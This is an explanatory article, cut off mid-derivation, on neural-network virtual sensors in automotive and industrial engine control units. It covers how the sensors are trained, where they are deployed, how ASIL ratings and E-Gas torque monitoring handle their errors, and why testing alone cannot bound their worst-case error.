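# Safety and assurance of neural-network sensors in automotive and industrial engine control

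## What is a neural-network sensor in an engine, and where is it used?

A neural-network sensor, or learned sensor, is software that uses a trained neural network to estimate a physical quantity in an engine, such as torque or the amount of fuel injected, from the readings of other sensors. It is a type of virtual sensor, which some engineers call a soft sensor. A virtual sensor is any program that computes a quantity instead of measuring it directly. Inventors filed patents on learned sensors for exhaust pollutants in 1993, and at least one supplier now reports that its customers' vehicles have a learned torque sensor.

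The software usually runs in the engine control unit (ECU), the embedded computer that reads an engine's sensors and commands fuel, air and ignition.

### The control unit and the quantities it lacks

An ECU repeatedly reads its sensors, computes how much air and fuel the next combustion needs, and sends commands to the injectors and valves. In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026) write that the ECU must balance power, fuel consumption and emissions while also managing the catalysts and filters in the exhaust. Their example is the air supply of a diesel engine. If there is too little air, the fuel burns incompletely, so the engine loses power and soot forms. Too much air raises the peak temperature in the cylinder, which increases the output of nitrogen oxides (NOx).

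The ECU can hold such a balance only if it has values for the quantities involved, and in a production engine it lacks several of them. Development cars carry many extra sensors, mostly for diagnosis and design work. Manufacturers remove many of these before production to save money, according to *Mercedes-Benz Simulates Hardware Sensors with Deep Neural Networks*, a customer story from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB. A single sensor for NOx or turbocharger speed can add a hundred dollars or more to the cost of each engine, a Honeywell manager estimates in Mobility Engineering Tech's undated article *Controlling Engines with Virtual Sensors*.

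Physical sensors have practical limits besides their cost. A NOx sensor works only once the exhaust is hot, so the ECU has no reading during a cold start. A substantial share of all tailpipe NOx escapes in that phase, before the exhaust treatment has warmed up (Zinage, Meckl and Bilionis, 2025, *Bayesian Calibration of Engine-out NOx Models for Engine-to-Engine Transferability*). Pressure sensors inside the cylinders need space and maintenance, so operators of industrial gas engines fit them only to large machines (Maschler, Ganssloser and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning Based Soft Sensors for Industrial Machinery*). Exhaust gas temperature is a key parameter of modern engine control, but production engines do not measure it directly (Brusa, Grossi and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling of Exhaust Gas Temperature at the Turbine Outlet Using Neural Networks*).

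An ECU sometimes needs an estimate even when it has a physical sensor. On-board diagnostics rules, which cover the self-checks that switch on a car's warning light, require the ECU to test whether a reading is plausible, which takes a second value to compare it with. Zinage and colleagues propose using a model to supply this reference value for NOx. A lasting gap between the two values would then point to a faulty sensor or an ageing catalyst.

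### Equations, tables and networks

Engineers have three established ways to compute a missing quantity, and one ECU often contains all of them.

A physical model starts from known laws. According to Mobility Engineering Tech, Honeywell's OnRAMP tool combines the ideal gas law, Bernoulli's equation and the conservation of mass and energy in a simplified engine model that runs faster than real time. Engineers fit the model's constants to test-bench data, and the model then estimates engine-out NOx, turbocharger speed and other unmeasured quantities. Such a model is readable because each term stands for something in the engine, but its accuracy is limited by the physics its designers can write down and the computing power available to run it.

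A lookup table, or map, needs no theory. Engineers measure the quantity at a grid of operating points, say at sixteen engine speeds and sixteen loads, and store the 256 results. In operation, the ECU interpolates between the nearest grid points. Further tables correct the value for air temperature or altitude. Engines still run mainly on maps because the method is simple, robust and reliable, as Kampmeier and colleagues put it. Its weakness is that the table grows rapidly as inputs are added. A full grid with sixteen points on each of five axes has more than a million entries. Engineers avoid such large grids by combining small correction tables, but each table has to be calibrated. *A Mathematical Modelling Approach Based on Artificial Neural Network* (2026) lists accuracy and calibration among the drawbacks of the conventional models.

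A neural network is a flexible formula with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training program fits to measured data. It can take many inputs at once without a grid. Dumarey's *Virtual sensor using Artificial Intelligence*, a propulsion supplier's account of its own product, assigns networks to cases where the physics is hard to describe and no table structure covers all operating conditions. A network is harder to inspect than a map, because an engineer can spot and correct a wrong cell in a map, whereas a single number in a network usually has no meaning of its own. Kampmeier and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using neural networks in production controllers. They instead train a network as a controller, read off its output at the grid points of the existing map and add those corrections to the map, so the car does not need to run the network. This loses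 a little precision but gives engineers a table they can inspect.

### A small network, step by step

These networks are small enough to write out. A network has K inputs, x₁ to x_K, which are sensor readings, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The inputs go to a row of hidden units. Unit j multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and adds an offset:

z_j = w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + … + w_jK·x_K + b_j

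It then applies the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero:

h_j = max(0, z_j)

The output is one more weighted sum, this time over the H hidden units:

ŷ = v₁·h₁ + v₂·h₂ + … + v_H·h_H + c

In an invented example with two inputs and two hidden units, the inputs are a fuel pressure of 0.6 and an injector opening time of 0.5. Unit 1 has weights 1.0 and 0.8 and offset −0.3, so z₁ = 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.7, and ReLU leaves it at 0.7. Unit 2 has weights −1.0 and 0.4 and offset 0.1, so z₂ = −0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, and ReLU sets it to 0. With output weights 0.5 and 0.9 and a final offset of 0.05, the estimate is 0.35 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.40.

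If the pressure then falls to 0.2, unit 1 gives 0.3, unit 2 rises from zero to 0.1, and the estimate is 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.29. If unit 2 had stayed at zero, the estimate would have been 0.20. Each unit therefore adds a bend to the function where it switches on, and between bends the estimate changes linearly with the inputs. With enough bends, the network can follow almost any smooth curve.

Some engine sensors use a recurrent network instead, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It carries internal values from one time step to the next, which suits quantities such as a temperature that depends on the past minute of driving.

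### Training and test error

A training program sets the network's weights using recorded examples for which a laboratory instrument measured the true value. It compares the network's estimate for each example with the true value, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the average squared error. It repeats this thousands of times.

A low error on those examples proves little, since a network with many weights can reproduce the quirks of its training data. Developers therefore hold back some of the data and compute the error on it afterwards; this is the test error. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, trained a fuel-injection sensor on 20,000 data points and tested it on 1,000 others. Their measure is the relative error, the difference between estimate and true value divided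 by the true value. In the example above, a true value of 0.42 gives (0.40 − 0.42)/0.42, or about −5%. To average over n test points they drop the sign:

mean relative error = (1/n) · Σ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|

where f(xᵢ) is the estimate for the i-th point and yᵢ the true value. Division by the true value makes small quantities count heavily. An error of 0.02 is 2.5% of an injection of 0.8 and 20% of an injection of 0.1.

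A neural network's test error indicates its accuracy only in conditions that resemble the test data. In *Virtual Sensor Development with Neural Network*, for example, Mazda engineers Kobayashi, Yano and colleagues (2023) used an LSTM network to estimate turbocharger speed on a 1.8-litre diesel engine, with a tolerance of 10,000 revolutions per minute. When they applied a network to an altitude of 3,000 metres, outside its training range, only 79% of its estimates met the tolerance. A much simpler regression formula, fitted to data from 0 to 2,000 metres, reached 94% at the same altitude, because air pressure falls with height in a regular pattern that the formula could extrapolate. They propose using the network inside its training range and switching to the formula outside it.

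Engines of the same type also differ from one another. Zinage and colleagues found constant offsets between the same sensors on different medium-duty Cummins diesel engines. When a model fitted to one engine is used on another, it responds to these offsets as if they were changes in operation. Zinage and colleagues keep the model and estimate each new engine's offsets from a small amount of that engine's data.

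### Why the networks stay small

Wong and colleagues gave their network a single layer of 32 hidden units because, they explained, the engine controller requires a small, simple network. With 40 inputs, for example, such a network would have 1,345 weights and offsets. *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network* (2025) gives an idea of the hardware. Its microcontroller, a common type for controlling electric motors, has 512 KiB of permanent memory and 128 KiB of working memory. The original network had 1,400 parameters, which take less than 6 kB at four bytes each, but the network has to share the chip with the rest of the control software.

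The network must also run quickly. A four-cylinder, four-stroke engine at 6,000 revolutions per minute fires every 5 milliseconds, and an estimate must be ready before the next combustion to influence it. Reducing the number of parameters does not guarantee a faster network. Pruning the motor-control network reduced the number of multiplications but increased its running time.

According to MathWorks, ECUs also lack support for the floating-point arithmetic that developers normally use to train networks. The code therefore has to use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. At a scale of 1/128, for example, the integer 96 stands for 0.75. Every weight and intermediate result then carries a rounding error.

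A small network can be nearly as accurate as a larger one. Maschler and colleagues compared networks with one, two and three hidden layers on a gas engine. The best one-layer network had a typical error of 1.45 degrees of crankshaft rotation, and the best three-layer network had 1.41. The preparation of the input signal affected accuracy far more than the number of layers did.

### From emission monitors to misfire detection

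The US patent application *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation*, filed on 5 August 1993, concerned factories and power plants, whose operators had to measure pollutants in the stack with expensive analysers. According to the patent, the rules allowed an analyser to be out of service for calibration at most 10% of the time, and beyond that regulators treated the plant as if it were emitting at the maximum level. The inventors proposed to connect an analyser temporarily, train a neural network to predict its reading from the plant's other sensors and control settings, and then remove it. A portable analyser would be used periodically to check the network, which the operator would retrain if the plant had changed. Another network would predict each input sensor's reading from the others, and its prediction would replace the reading of any sensor that had failed.

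Three months later, on 5 November 1993, a second application extended the idea to cars. *Virtual emissions monitor for automobile and associated control system* (Keeler, Havener and colleagues, 1997), a Pavilion Technologies patent that continues that application, also lets the prediction act on the engine. If the predicted emissions exceed a threshold, the system computes new control settings. This earliest design for a car already had a simple check between the network and the engine, applying the new settings only if they stay within a fixed limit and otherwise falling back on a default.

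Training data were hard to obtain from the start because each example needs a measured true value. A later patent, *Virtual vehicle sensors based on neural networks*, addressed this by calibrating an engine simulation with a few measurements and training the network on the simulation's output. The patents describe designs but do not show that anyone sold a car with such a sensor.

In 2004, Ford announced that a production car, the Aston Martin DB9, used a neural network. *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood* (Thomas, 2004), a text from Ford's own communications department, calls the DB9 the first car with a neural network in its engine control module. The network detected misfires (failed combustions) from small disturbances in the crankshaft's rotation. Strictly speaking, it was a classifier, because it sorted events into misfires and normal combustions rather than estimating a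 quantity. The DB9 needed it because its twelve cylinders fire so often that conventional software could not meet the legal requirements for misfire detection. At the time, the network ran on a separate chip that cost about $5.

Ford's team drove the car under many conditions, provoked misfires, and kept about 30% of the data for testing. It then recorded new data with a different vehicle for a final trial. The engineers treated false alarms as the most serious error because they light the warning lamp and send the owner to the workshop unnecessarily. When the misfire count reached a set number, the system shut down the affected cylinder to protect the catalytic converter.

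### Series production and prototypes today

The head of the Ford team named engine torque as a possible future application, and torque is now the quantity with an explicit claim of series use. Dumarey states that a neural torque sensor replaced some of its older empirical models and is currently used in vehicles made by its customers. The company says the sensor is more accurate and more robust to environmental conditions. It gives no error figures and names no vehicle, so its own statement is the only support for these claims. Dumarey also reports a similar approach for modelling engine-out emissions, and recent engines use this modelling to comply with on-board diagnostics rules.

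At the other end of the market, *AI Based Models as Virtual Sensors to Replace Real Sensors* (Chouhan, Bulandani and colleagues, 2026) describes models of the torque and exhaust temperature of a 125 cc single-cylinder engine, converted into code for an ECU. The work is a prototype intended to remove the physical sensors and cut the cost of each vehicle.

Mercedes-Benz has implemented a neural-network piston-pressure sensor on an ECU. Deuschl (2022), a developer at the company, presented it in a talk, *Implementation of a Virtual Sensor on an ECU Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. The team trained an LSTM network, converted all its numbers to fixed point and checked the result in simulation. An outside firm then integrated it with the other ECU software. MathWorks, whose tools the team used, reports that the network met the memory and speed requirements and that automated conversion made development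 about six times faster than the earlier manual method. Neither account describes the sensor being used in customers' cars.

Neural-network sensors are attractive for industrial engines because they can be retrofitted to machines that stay in service for decades. Maschler and colleagues studied a 12-litre, six-cylinder gas engine with an output of 210 kW in a combined heat and power plant. They estimated the duration of combustion, which an operator needs to balance the cylinders, from crankshaft speed alone. Temporary pressure sensors in all six cylinders supplied the true values for more than 500,000 working cycles. The typical error was 0.94 degrees of crankshaft rotation when averaged over the engine, but between 1.43 and 1.76 degrees for individual cylinders. The larger error is the relevant one, because balancing requires a value for each cylinder. The error tended to grow with distance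 from the speed sensor, perhaps because the crankshaft twists under load. All the data came from one engine.

Mazda's neural-network sensor for intake temperature and turbocharger speed is also a prototype. Kobayashi and colleagues ran an LSTM layer of only ten units in a moving test car, and its errors stayed within 5 °C and 10,000 revolutions per minute 97% of the time. The network ran outside the production ECU, and they had yet to test it on that unit.

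Many developers are working on estimating NOx, though not all of them use neural networks. Kumar, Dahodwala and Thawrani (2026), in *Virtual Sensor Development for Real-Time Estimation of Transient NOx Emissions*, compared methods that combine many decision trees. Their estimates accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in NOx on known data and at least 95.3% under unseen conditions, and they call for more training data. Zinage and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that supplies an uncertainty with each estimate. Both are virtual sensors but not learned sensors in the sense defined above. Ngyuen, Modabberian and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to estimate NOx and carbon dioxide on a four-cylinder marine engine from cylinder pressure and other engine data.

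The published figures cannot be ranked against each other because three groups each tested on their own engine and reported a different measure: degrees of crankshaft rotation, the share of time within a tolerance, and the proportion of variation explained.

Electric drives pose the same problem, because it is hard to put a sensor inside a spinning rotor. *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration* (2025) reports a neural model that estimates motor temperature with an average error below 1 °C. Commercial products in this field rely more on physics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Italian startup Newtwen raises €7.5m for EV ‘virtual sensors’* (2026), Newtwen condenses a detailed heat-flow simulation into a few equations and has tried neural refinement in research. The article found little public information on whether any customer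 has reached volume production.

Toolmakers now sell standard products that convert a trained network into ECU code. ETAS's *Deploy AI models to embedded systems with high quality* (2026) advertises the Embedded AI Coder, which Chouhan and colleagues used. ETAS, a Bosch subsidiary, says that Bosch widely deploys functions built with this tool in series products, but names none of them. In July 2026 dSPACE, another toolmaker, announced a competing product and listed virtual sensors among its typical uses. dSPACE's *From AI Model to Production Code* (2026) promises code that has a predictable running time and follows the MISRA guidelines, a set of rules for writing C programs in safety-related systems. The tool also runs automatic back-to-back tests, which feed the same inputs to the original network and the generated code and compare the outputs. These tests can reveal a faulty translation,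 but not whether the original network was wrong about the engine.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

A wrong estimate may endanger people, depending on what the ECU does with it. Such risks fall under functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly or failing harmlessly. Its general standard, IEC 61508, covers industrial equipment of all kinds, and ISO 26262 adapts it to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Both standards grade safety functions by integrity level, with higher levels requiring more rigorous development.

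In road vehicles the grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (2018), for instance, follows this part of ISO 26262 for faulty throttle signals in fuel-cell hybrid vehicles. They then rate each hazard in a given driving situation on three scales:

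- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, fatal injuries or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, a situation that occurs very rarely, to E4, one that occurs in much everyday driving.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avert the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

The standard uses a table to turn the ratings into a level, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Hazards with a lower sum are labelled QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures under the standard. Suppose a fault makes a car accelerate by itself in town. People could die (S3) and town driving is common (E4). If engineers judge that 95% of drivers would brake in time (C2), the sum is 9 and the hazard is rated ASIL C. If they judge that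 only 80% would (C3), it is rated ASIL D.

Industry assigns a protective function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much the function must reduce a risk. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on at most one demand in ten. Each further level divides that limit by ten, down to one in ten thousand for SIL 4. These limits apply to random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so a higher level requires stricter methods of designing and testing it.

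An ASIL is assigned to a hazard and to the safety goal that counters it, and the components involved inherit it. No single level therefore applies to all learned sensors, although Chouhan and colleagues write that models of their kind need to satisfy ASIL D. A torque network that only feeds a fuel-consumption display would probably rate QM, but would inherit a high level if the ECU relied on it to detect unintended acceleration. ISO 26262 has little bearing on a NOx estimate that can be badly wrong without injuring anyone in traffic, although the manufacturer may be breaking emission law.

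## What happens when the estimate is wrong, and why is testing not enough?

A wrong estimate does harm through the commands that the ECU derives from it. In current engines, most of those commands are meant to produce a target torque. Bosch's data sheet for a family of ECUs, *Electronic control unit Motronic*, calls torque the key criterion for all requirements on the engine. The ECU converts the accelerator pedal's position into a desired torque, then computes the throttle opening, ignition timing and fuel quantity that should produce it. A learned sensor can supply a value anywhere in this calculation, and its error then reaches the throttle or the injectors.

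### An error that feedback cannot remove

Suppose a diesel engine needs 20 mg of fuel per injection, and a learned sensor estimates the injected quantity 10% too low. The injector delivers 20 mg, the sensor estimates 18 mg, and the controller adds the 2 mg that seem to be missing. The true quantity is now 22 mg and the estimate is 19.8 mg, so the controller adds another 0.2 mg. After a few more injections, the estimate reaches 20 mg and the corrections stop, leaving the engine with about 22.2 mg per injection, 11% too much.

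If e is the sensor's relative error, the estimate equals (1 + e) times the true quantity. The controller holds the estimate at the target, so

true quantity = target / (1 + e)

An error of −10% gives 1/0.9, or 11% too much fuel. An error of +10% gives 1/1.1, or 9% too little.

Feedback normally makes an engine more accurate. If a worn injector delivered 10% too little fuel and the sensor were correct, the same controller would lengthen the injection until the shortfall disappeared. It cannot correct a sensor error this way because it has no second value for the fuel quantity to compare with the sensor's.

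The effect of the extra fuel depends on the engine. A diesel usually has more air than it needs, so its torque rises roughly in step with the fuel, by about a tenth here. Near full load there is too little air to burn the extra fuel, which produces soot and hotter exhaust. In a gasoline engine, the air largely sets the torque and the ECU meters fuel to match it. With 11% too much fuel, the cylinder holds only 90% of the air needed for complete combustion. The driver may notice little, but the exhaust contains more carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than the catalyst can convert. With 9% too little fuel, the exhaust contains excess oxygen and the catalyst can no longer break down NOx. Most gasoline engines have an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, which gives the ECU the missing second value and lets it correct a lasting error. That sensor does not work in the first seconds after a cold start.

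### Danger, damage and illegal emissions

Errors in other estimates have different effects:

| Wrong estimate | What the ECU does | Likely effect | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque too low | Adds air and fuel | The car accelerates more than the driver wants | Danger to people |
| Torque too high | Cuts air and fuel | The engine hesitates, or stalls at idle | Danger to people in traffic |
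| Exhaust temperature too low | Fails to protect hot parts | The turbocharger or catalyst overheats | Damage, in rare cases fire |
| NOx too low | Doses too little of the fluid that breaks down NOx | The tailpipe emits more NOx | Breach of emission law |
| Injected fuel too low | Injects more | Extra torque, soot or hotter exhaust | Any of the three |

The US road safety agency NHTSA has published worked ratings of the danger to people. The gasoline-hybrid volume of *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (2019) covers eight hazards. It rates the seven common to all the hybrid designs across 69 driving situations and keeps the most severe rating for each. Uncontrolled propulsion received ASIL D, as did loss of power or stalling. Insufficient propulsion received ASIL C. Uncontrolled propulsion from a standstill received only ASIL B because any impact would happen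 at low speed.

These ratings depend partly on judgement. The analysts disagreed about the rating for insufficient propulsion and found no public statistics on how often drivers can control such faults. The rating for stalling still matters in practice, because switching off the engine is the simplest reaction to a suspicious torque and can itself put people in danger.

Engine damage costs the owner or manufacturer money, but it receives no ASIL unless it can injure someone. The distinction is not always clear. For example, a lean mixture can cause misfires that send unburned fuel into the catalyst, where it burns and can make the catalyst hot enough to ignite nearby material.

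Excess emissions fall under emission law, but they also injure people across a population, and engineers have started to borrow functional-safety methods to limit them. Kmieć, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Application of automotive safety design methodologies*, apply such methods to exhaust treatment under Euro 7, the European Union's new emission rules. They explain that Euro 7 and California's rules for heavy vehicles cover each vehicle's compliance throughout its life. A learned NOx sensor that drifts in an ageing car therefore matters legally even if the same sensor was accurate in the car the manufacturer submitted for approval.

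### The E-Gas concept

In older cars a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Electronic throttle control replaced the cable with software, so a faulty program or processor could open the throttle without the driver touching the pedal. The German car industry developed a common defence, the E-Gas monitoring concept, named after the electronic accelerator ("gas") pedal. A working group of the VDA, the industry's association, standardised it, according to a microcontroller safety manual from Texas Instruments (2023). It is a recommendation, according to *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013), whereas ISO 26262 is a formal standard. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016) write in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* that drive-by-wire systems have used the E-Gas concept's three levels since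 the 1990s. In a Bosch patent on a related design, *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units*, the aim is that a single fault must not increase the engine's power.

Level 1 is normal engine control. Its programs read the pedal, compute the desired torque, command the actuators, and run routine checks for broken wires and implausible signals. Most learned sensors would belong here.

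Level 2 checks the result of Level 1. It computes the largest torque that the driver's behaviour could justify and compares it with the torque that the engine is producing. Another Bosch patent, by Plagge, Dunke and colleagues, in *Method and device for controlling a drive unit*, gives one version of the calculation:

1. From the engine speed, the program looks up a minimum limit, which applies when the pedal is released, and a maximum limit.
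2. It raises the minimum for a cold engine, for catalyst heating and for consumers such as the air conditioning.
3. It interpolates between the two limits according to the pedal position and engine speed.
4. When the driver lifts off the pedal, it delays and smooths the fall of the limit, because air in the intake manifold keeps the torque up for a moment.
5. It lowers the limit where extra torque would disturb the driver most, for example when the pedal is released and the engine is turning faster than idle.
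6. If the actual torque exceeds the limit, it caps the desired torque or cuts off the fuel.

In symbols, step 3 is

permissible torque = minimum + w · (maximum − minimum)

where w runs from 0 to 1. With invented limits of 30 and 250 newton-metres (N·m) and w = 0.2, the permissible torque is 74 N·m. Suppose the driver's request corresponds to 60 N·m. If the fuel error described above raises the torque by 11%, the engine produces 67 N·m and Level 2 does not react. It would react only at an excess of more than 23%.

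Level 3 checks the processor, because Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same one and a hardware defect could corrupt both. Bederna (2005), in *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle*, describes the method Bosch used. A separate monitoring module sends the processor a question. The processor answers by running selected parts of the monitoring program on test data, and the module compares the answer bit for bit with the stored solution. If the answer is wrong, the module can trigger a reaction by itself. This test finds a defective memory cell or arithmetic unit but not a badly trained network, which gives wrong estimates even when the processor works correctly.

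An engineer's summary, nvdungx's *EGAS Architecture Concept*, lists the design guidelines behind the levels. Monitoring should be simple and robust. A single error, even combined with an undetected older one, should lead only to reactions the driver can control. The ECU should test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle. Reactions should come in stages, and the system may stop the engine only when no other controllable reaction is possible. That last guideline fits the high rating the NHTSA analysts gave to stalling.

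Engineers are still extending the permissible-torque check to hybrids, in which separate controllers for the vehicle, the engine and the motor all influence torque. *Research on Torque Management Safety Monitoring Control for Hybrid Vehicles* (2025) describes a design that covers unexpected deceleration as well as acceleration.

### Three places for a learned sensor

A developer can use a learned sensor in Level 1, as a backup for a physical sensor, or in the monitor. The same estimation error carries a different risk in each role.

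In Level 1, a conventional monitor limits the consequences of the network's errors. However large the error, Level 2 intervenes once the torque passes the limit. Engineers can therefore rely mainly on the monitor for safety, and they can inspect it line by line. The 1993 design for an emissions monitor was similar, applying a network's settings only within a fixed range. The protection covers only what the monitor measures, so the engine in the example above could run with 11% too much fuel for years.

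A network used as a backup takes over when the physical sensor fails. While the sensor works, the ECU can compare the two values continuously, which yields far more test data than any laboratory campaign. The comparison ends when the sensor fails, which is when the network's accuracy begins to matter. Earlier comparisons may also not cover the conditions after the failure, because a fault that disables the sensor, such as a damaged wiring harness, can also disturb the network's inputs. If the values are never compared beforehand, an error in the network can go unnoticed until the network is needed.

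A backup can also check whether a working sensor's readings are plausible. A disagreement shows that one value is wrong but not which one. If the network is wrong, the ECU may reject a good sensor and reduce the engine's power unnecessarily. If the network's error matches the sensor's, the ECU misses the fault.

A learned sensor could supply the actual torque for the monitor's Level 2 comparison. A more accurate torque value would allow tighter limits. But if the network reads 20% low and the limit is 74 N·m, the engine can produce 92.5 N·m before the monitor reacts, about 54% more than the 60 N·m the driver requested. Level 3 would not catch this error, since it checks only the arithmetic. Using a network in the monitor also conflicts with the guideline that monitoring should be simple, and the network would have to meet the monitor's high integrity level. The worst arrangement uses the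 same network in Level 1 and Level 2, because one low estimate would then both cause the excess torque and hide it from the monitor.

### Does a monitor make guarantees about the network unnecessary?

If Level 2 stops every dangerous torque whatever its cause, nobody needs to prove anything about the network in Level 1. This argument deserves consideration because the monitor also covers stuck throttles and corrupted memory, which a proof about the network would not cover. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the safety work. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* already counts torque monitoring in combustion engines among the well-established safety functions.

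Some of the replies come from engineers who built such monitors. One is that the monitor's limits have to be wide. Plagge and colleagues explain that air-conditioning compressors and torque converters load the engine so heavily that the monitor has to allow relatively large torques, or the car would become hard to drive. Bederna adds that Level 1 learns the exact end positions of the pedal sensor, which can shift the pedal signal, so the monitor must also allow for the largest possible offset. A learned sensor creates the same difficulty if the monitor has to tolerate whatever corrections Level 1 makes based on the sensor's estimates.

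*Mitigating Unintended Acceleration Deceleration Hazards* (2023) proposes a more systematic, five-step method for setting such tolerances for the torque command of electric trucks. It also notes that each additional safety-related signal adds complexity and cost, which is a reason to limit the number of inputs to the monitor.

That economy means Level 2 shares inputs with the functions it monitors. Bederna says it would ideally have its own sensors, but this would double their number. In practice it works with a few signals, and the check gets worse as engines gain functions. Bederna singles out gasoline direct injection, where the injected fuel mass helps determine the engine's power. A monitor for such an engine needs to know the fuel quantity, which may be what a learned sensor is there to estimate.

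If both levels share an input, both can miss an error in it. In a diesel engine, for example, the flow through an injector rises roughly with the square root of the fuel pressure. If the pressure sensor reads 19% low, even a correct formula or a perfect network will underestimate the fuel quantity by 10%, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. Level 1 then injects 11% too much. If Level 2 computes torque from the same pressure reading, its result is also 10% low and matches the 60 N·m the driver requested. Only an independent check of the pressure sensor, or of the car's actual acceleration, would reveal the error. A proof about the network would not help either, unless its assumptions covered a pressure error of that size.

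Other hazards do not involve excess torque. An engine can overheat its catalyst or exceed its NOx limit while producing the torque the driver wants. A monitor that checks only for excess torque also misses too little torque, and its reaction may stall the engine. Developers can add monitors for temperature and emissions, but each needs a second, trustworthy value for the quantity it checks, and manufacturers often adopt a learned sensor because they have no such value.

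Bederna suggested that the ECU could run the important Level 1 programs on test data instead of using the separate monitoring programs of Level 2. These tests would find hardware faults during operation, but several developers would have to find design and software errors before delivery, by checking one another's work and comparing it with a simulation. This division is reasonable for a hand-written program, but with a neural network, safety would depend entirely on knowing how wrong the estimate can become before the car is sold.

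The two approaches can also support each other. If developers had a certified bound of 10% on the fuel sensor's error, they would know that the sensor alone could raise the torque in the example to at most 67 N·m, which is too low to trigger the 74 N·m limit and cause a needless loss of power. Such a bound is helpful but not essential for excess torque when the monitor uses independent signals. It is far more important when the monitor depends on the network or when no monitor measures the hazard.

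### What 1,000 successful tests prove

Developers could try to measure the error by testing alone. They would define a failure, say an estimate more than 10% from the true value, and count the failures in a test set, such as the 1,000 points Wong and colleagues used for their fuel-injection sensor.

If a sensor fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sensor that fails 0.3% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 tests in a row. So 1,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For n tests without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/n. A single failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

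Even a low failure rate can mean frequent failures in an engine. In a four-stroke engine, each cylinder fires once every two revolutions, so at 3,000 revolutions per minute, four cylinders complete 4 × 1,500 = 6,000 combustion cycles a minute. A failure rate of 0.3% per cycle would mean 18 failures a minute. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the 1,000 failure-free tests cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%.

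A million successful tests would lower the bound to 0.0003%, about one failure an hour, but only if the tests were independent. An engine on a test bench completes a million combustions in under three hours, and successive combustions are nearly identical. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, 1,000 combustions take ten seconds. If speed, load and temperature hardly change in that time, all 1,000 test the same operating point.

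Tests also have to represent the conditions in which the engine will later be used. Suppose the sensor always fails during cold starts at high altitude, which account for one in 2,000 of all combustions. A random sample of 1,000 combustions has a 61% chance of containing none of these. The overall failure rate is only 0.05%, well below the bound, yet a driver who lives in the mountains would encounter the fault every winter morning. Clustered failures are also more harmful, because a persistent error gives the controller time to settle at the wrong fuel quantity, whereas the engine's inertia smooths out a single wrong injection among hundreds.

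Showing by testing alone that dangerous failures are rare enough would take an impractical amount of time. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The target does not apply to software, but it indicates how rare dangerous failures need to be. To support such a rate by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 customer cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours.

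No realistic number of road tests can cover the effects of sensor noise. Each test uses one set of readings, but noise could have shifted every reading slightly up or down. For a network with 40 inputs, trying only the highest and lowest value of each input around a single test point means 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, which would take almost 13 days at a million evaluations a second. Even then, the largest error might lie between the tested combinations, at a point where the network's function bends.

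## How can the largest possible error of a network be computed?

Verification software calculates with a whole range of readings at once, so its result also holds for untested combinations within that range. This works well for ReLU networks because they consist only of weighted sums and a function that replaces negative values with zero, and a program can compute both for ranges as well as for single numbers.

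### Perturbation sets and certified bounds

Suppose the ECU has the readings x, and the reading of sensor i can be off by up to ε_i. The perturbation set B(x) contains all the readings z that this noise could have produced:

B(x) = all z with |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i for every input i

For two inputs the set is a rectangle, and for more it is a box with one dimension per input. Wong and colleagues based the size of their box on the noise they observed in the fuel sensor's inputs. They allowed 1% for every value in a time series from one sensor and 0.1% for a single reading from another.

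The worst-case error is the largest error anywhere in the box:

worst-case error = max |f(z) − y| over all z in B(x)

The true value y stays fixed, because noise changes the reading but not the fuel. A certified bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the worst-case error. A bound of 500% might be correct but useless, so verifiers are judged by how tight a bound they can prove in a given time.

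Most of them compute a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the network's output over the box. A bound on the error follows directly:

worst-case error ≤ max(|ℓ − y|, |u − y|)

An invented network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand:

ŷ = 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.05)

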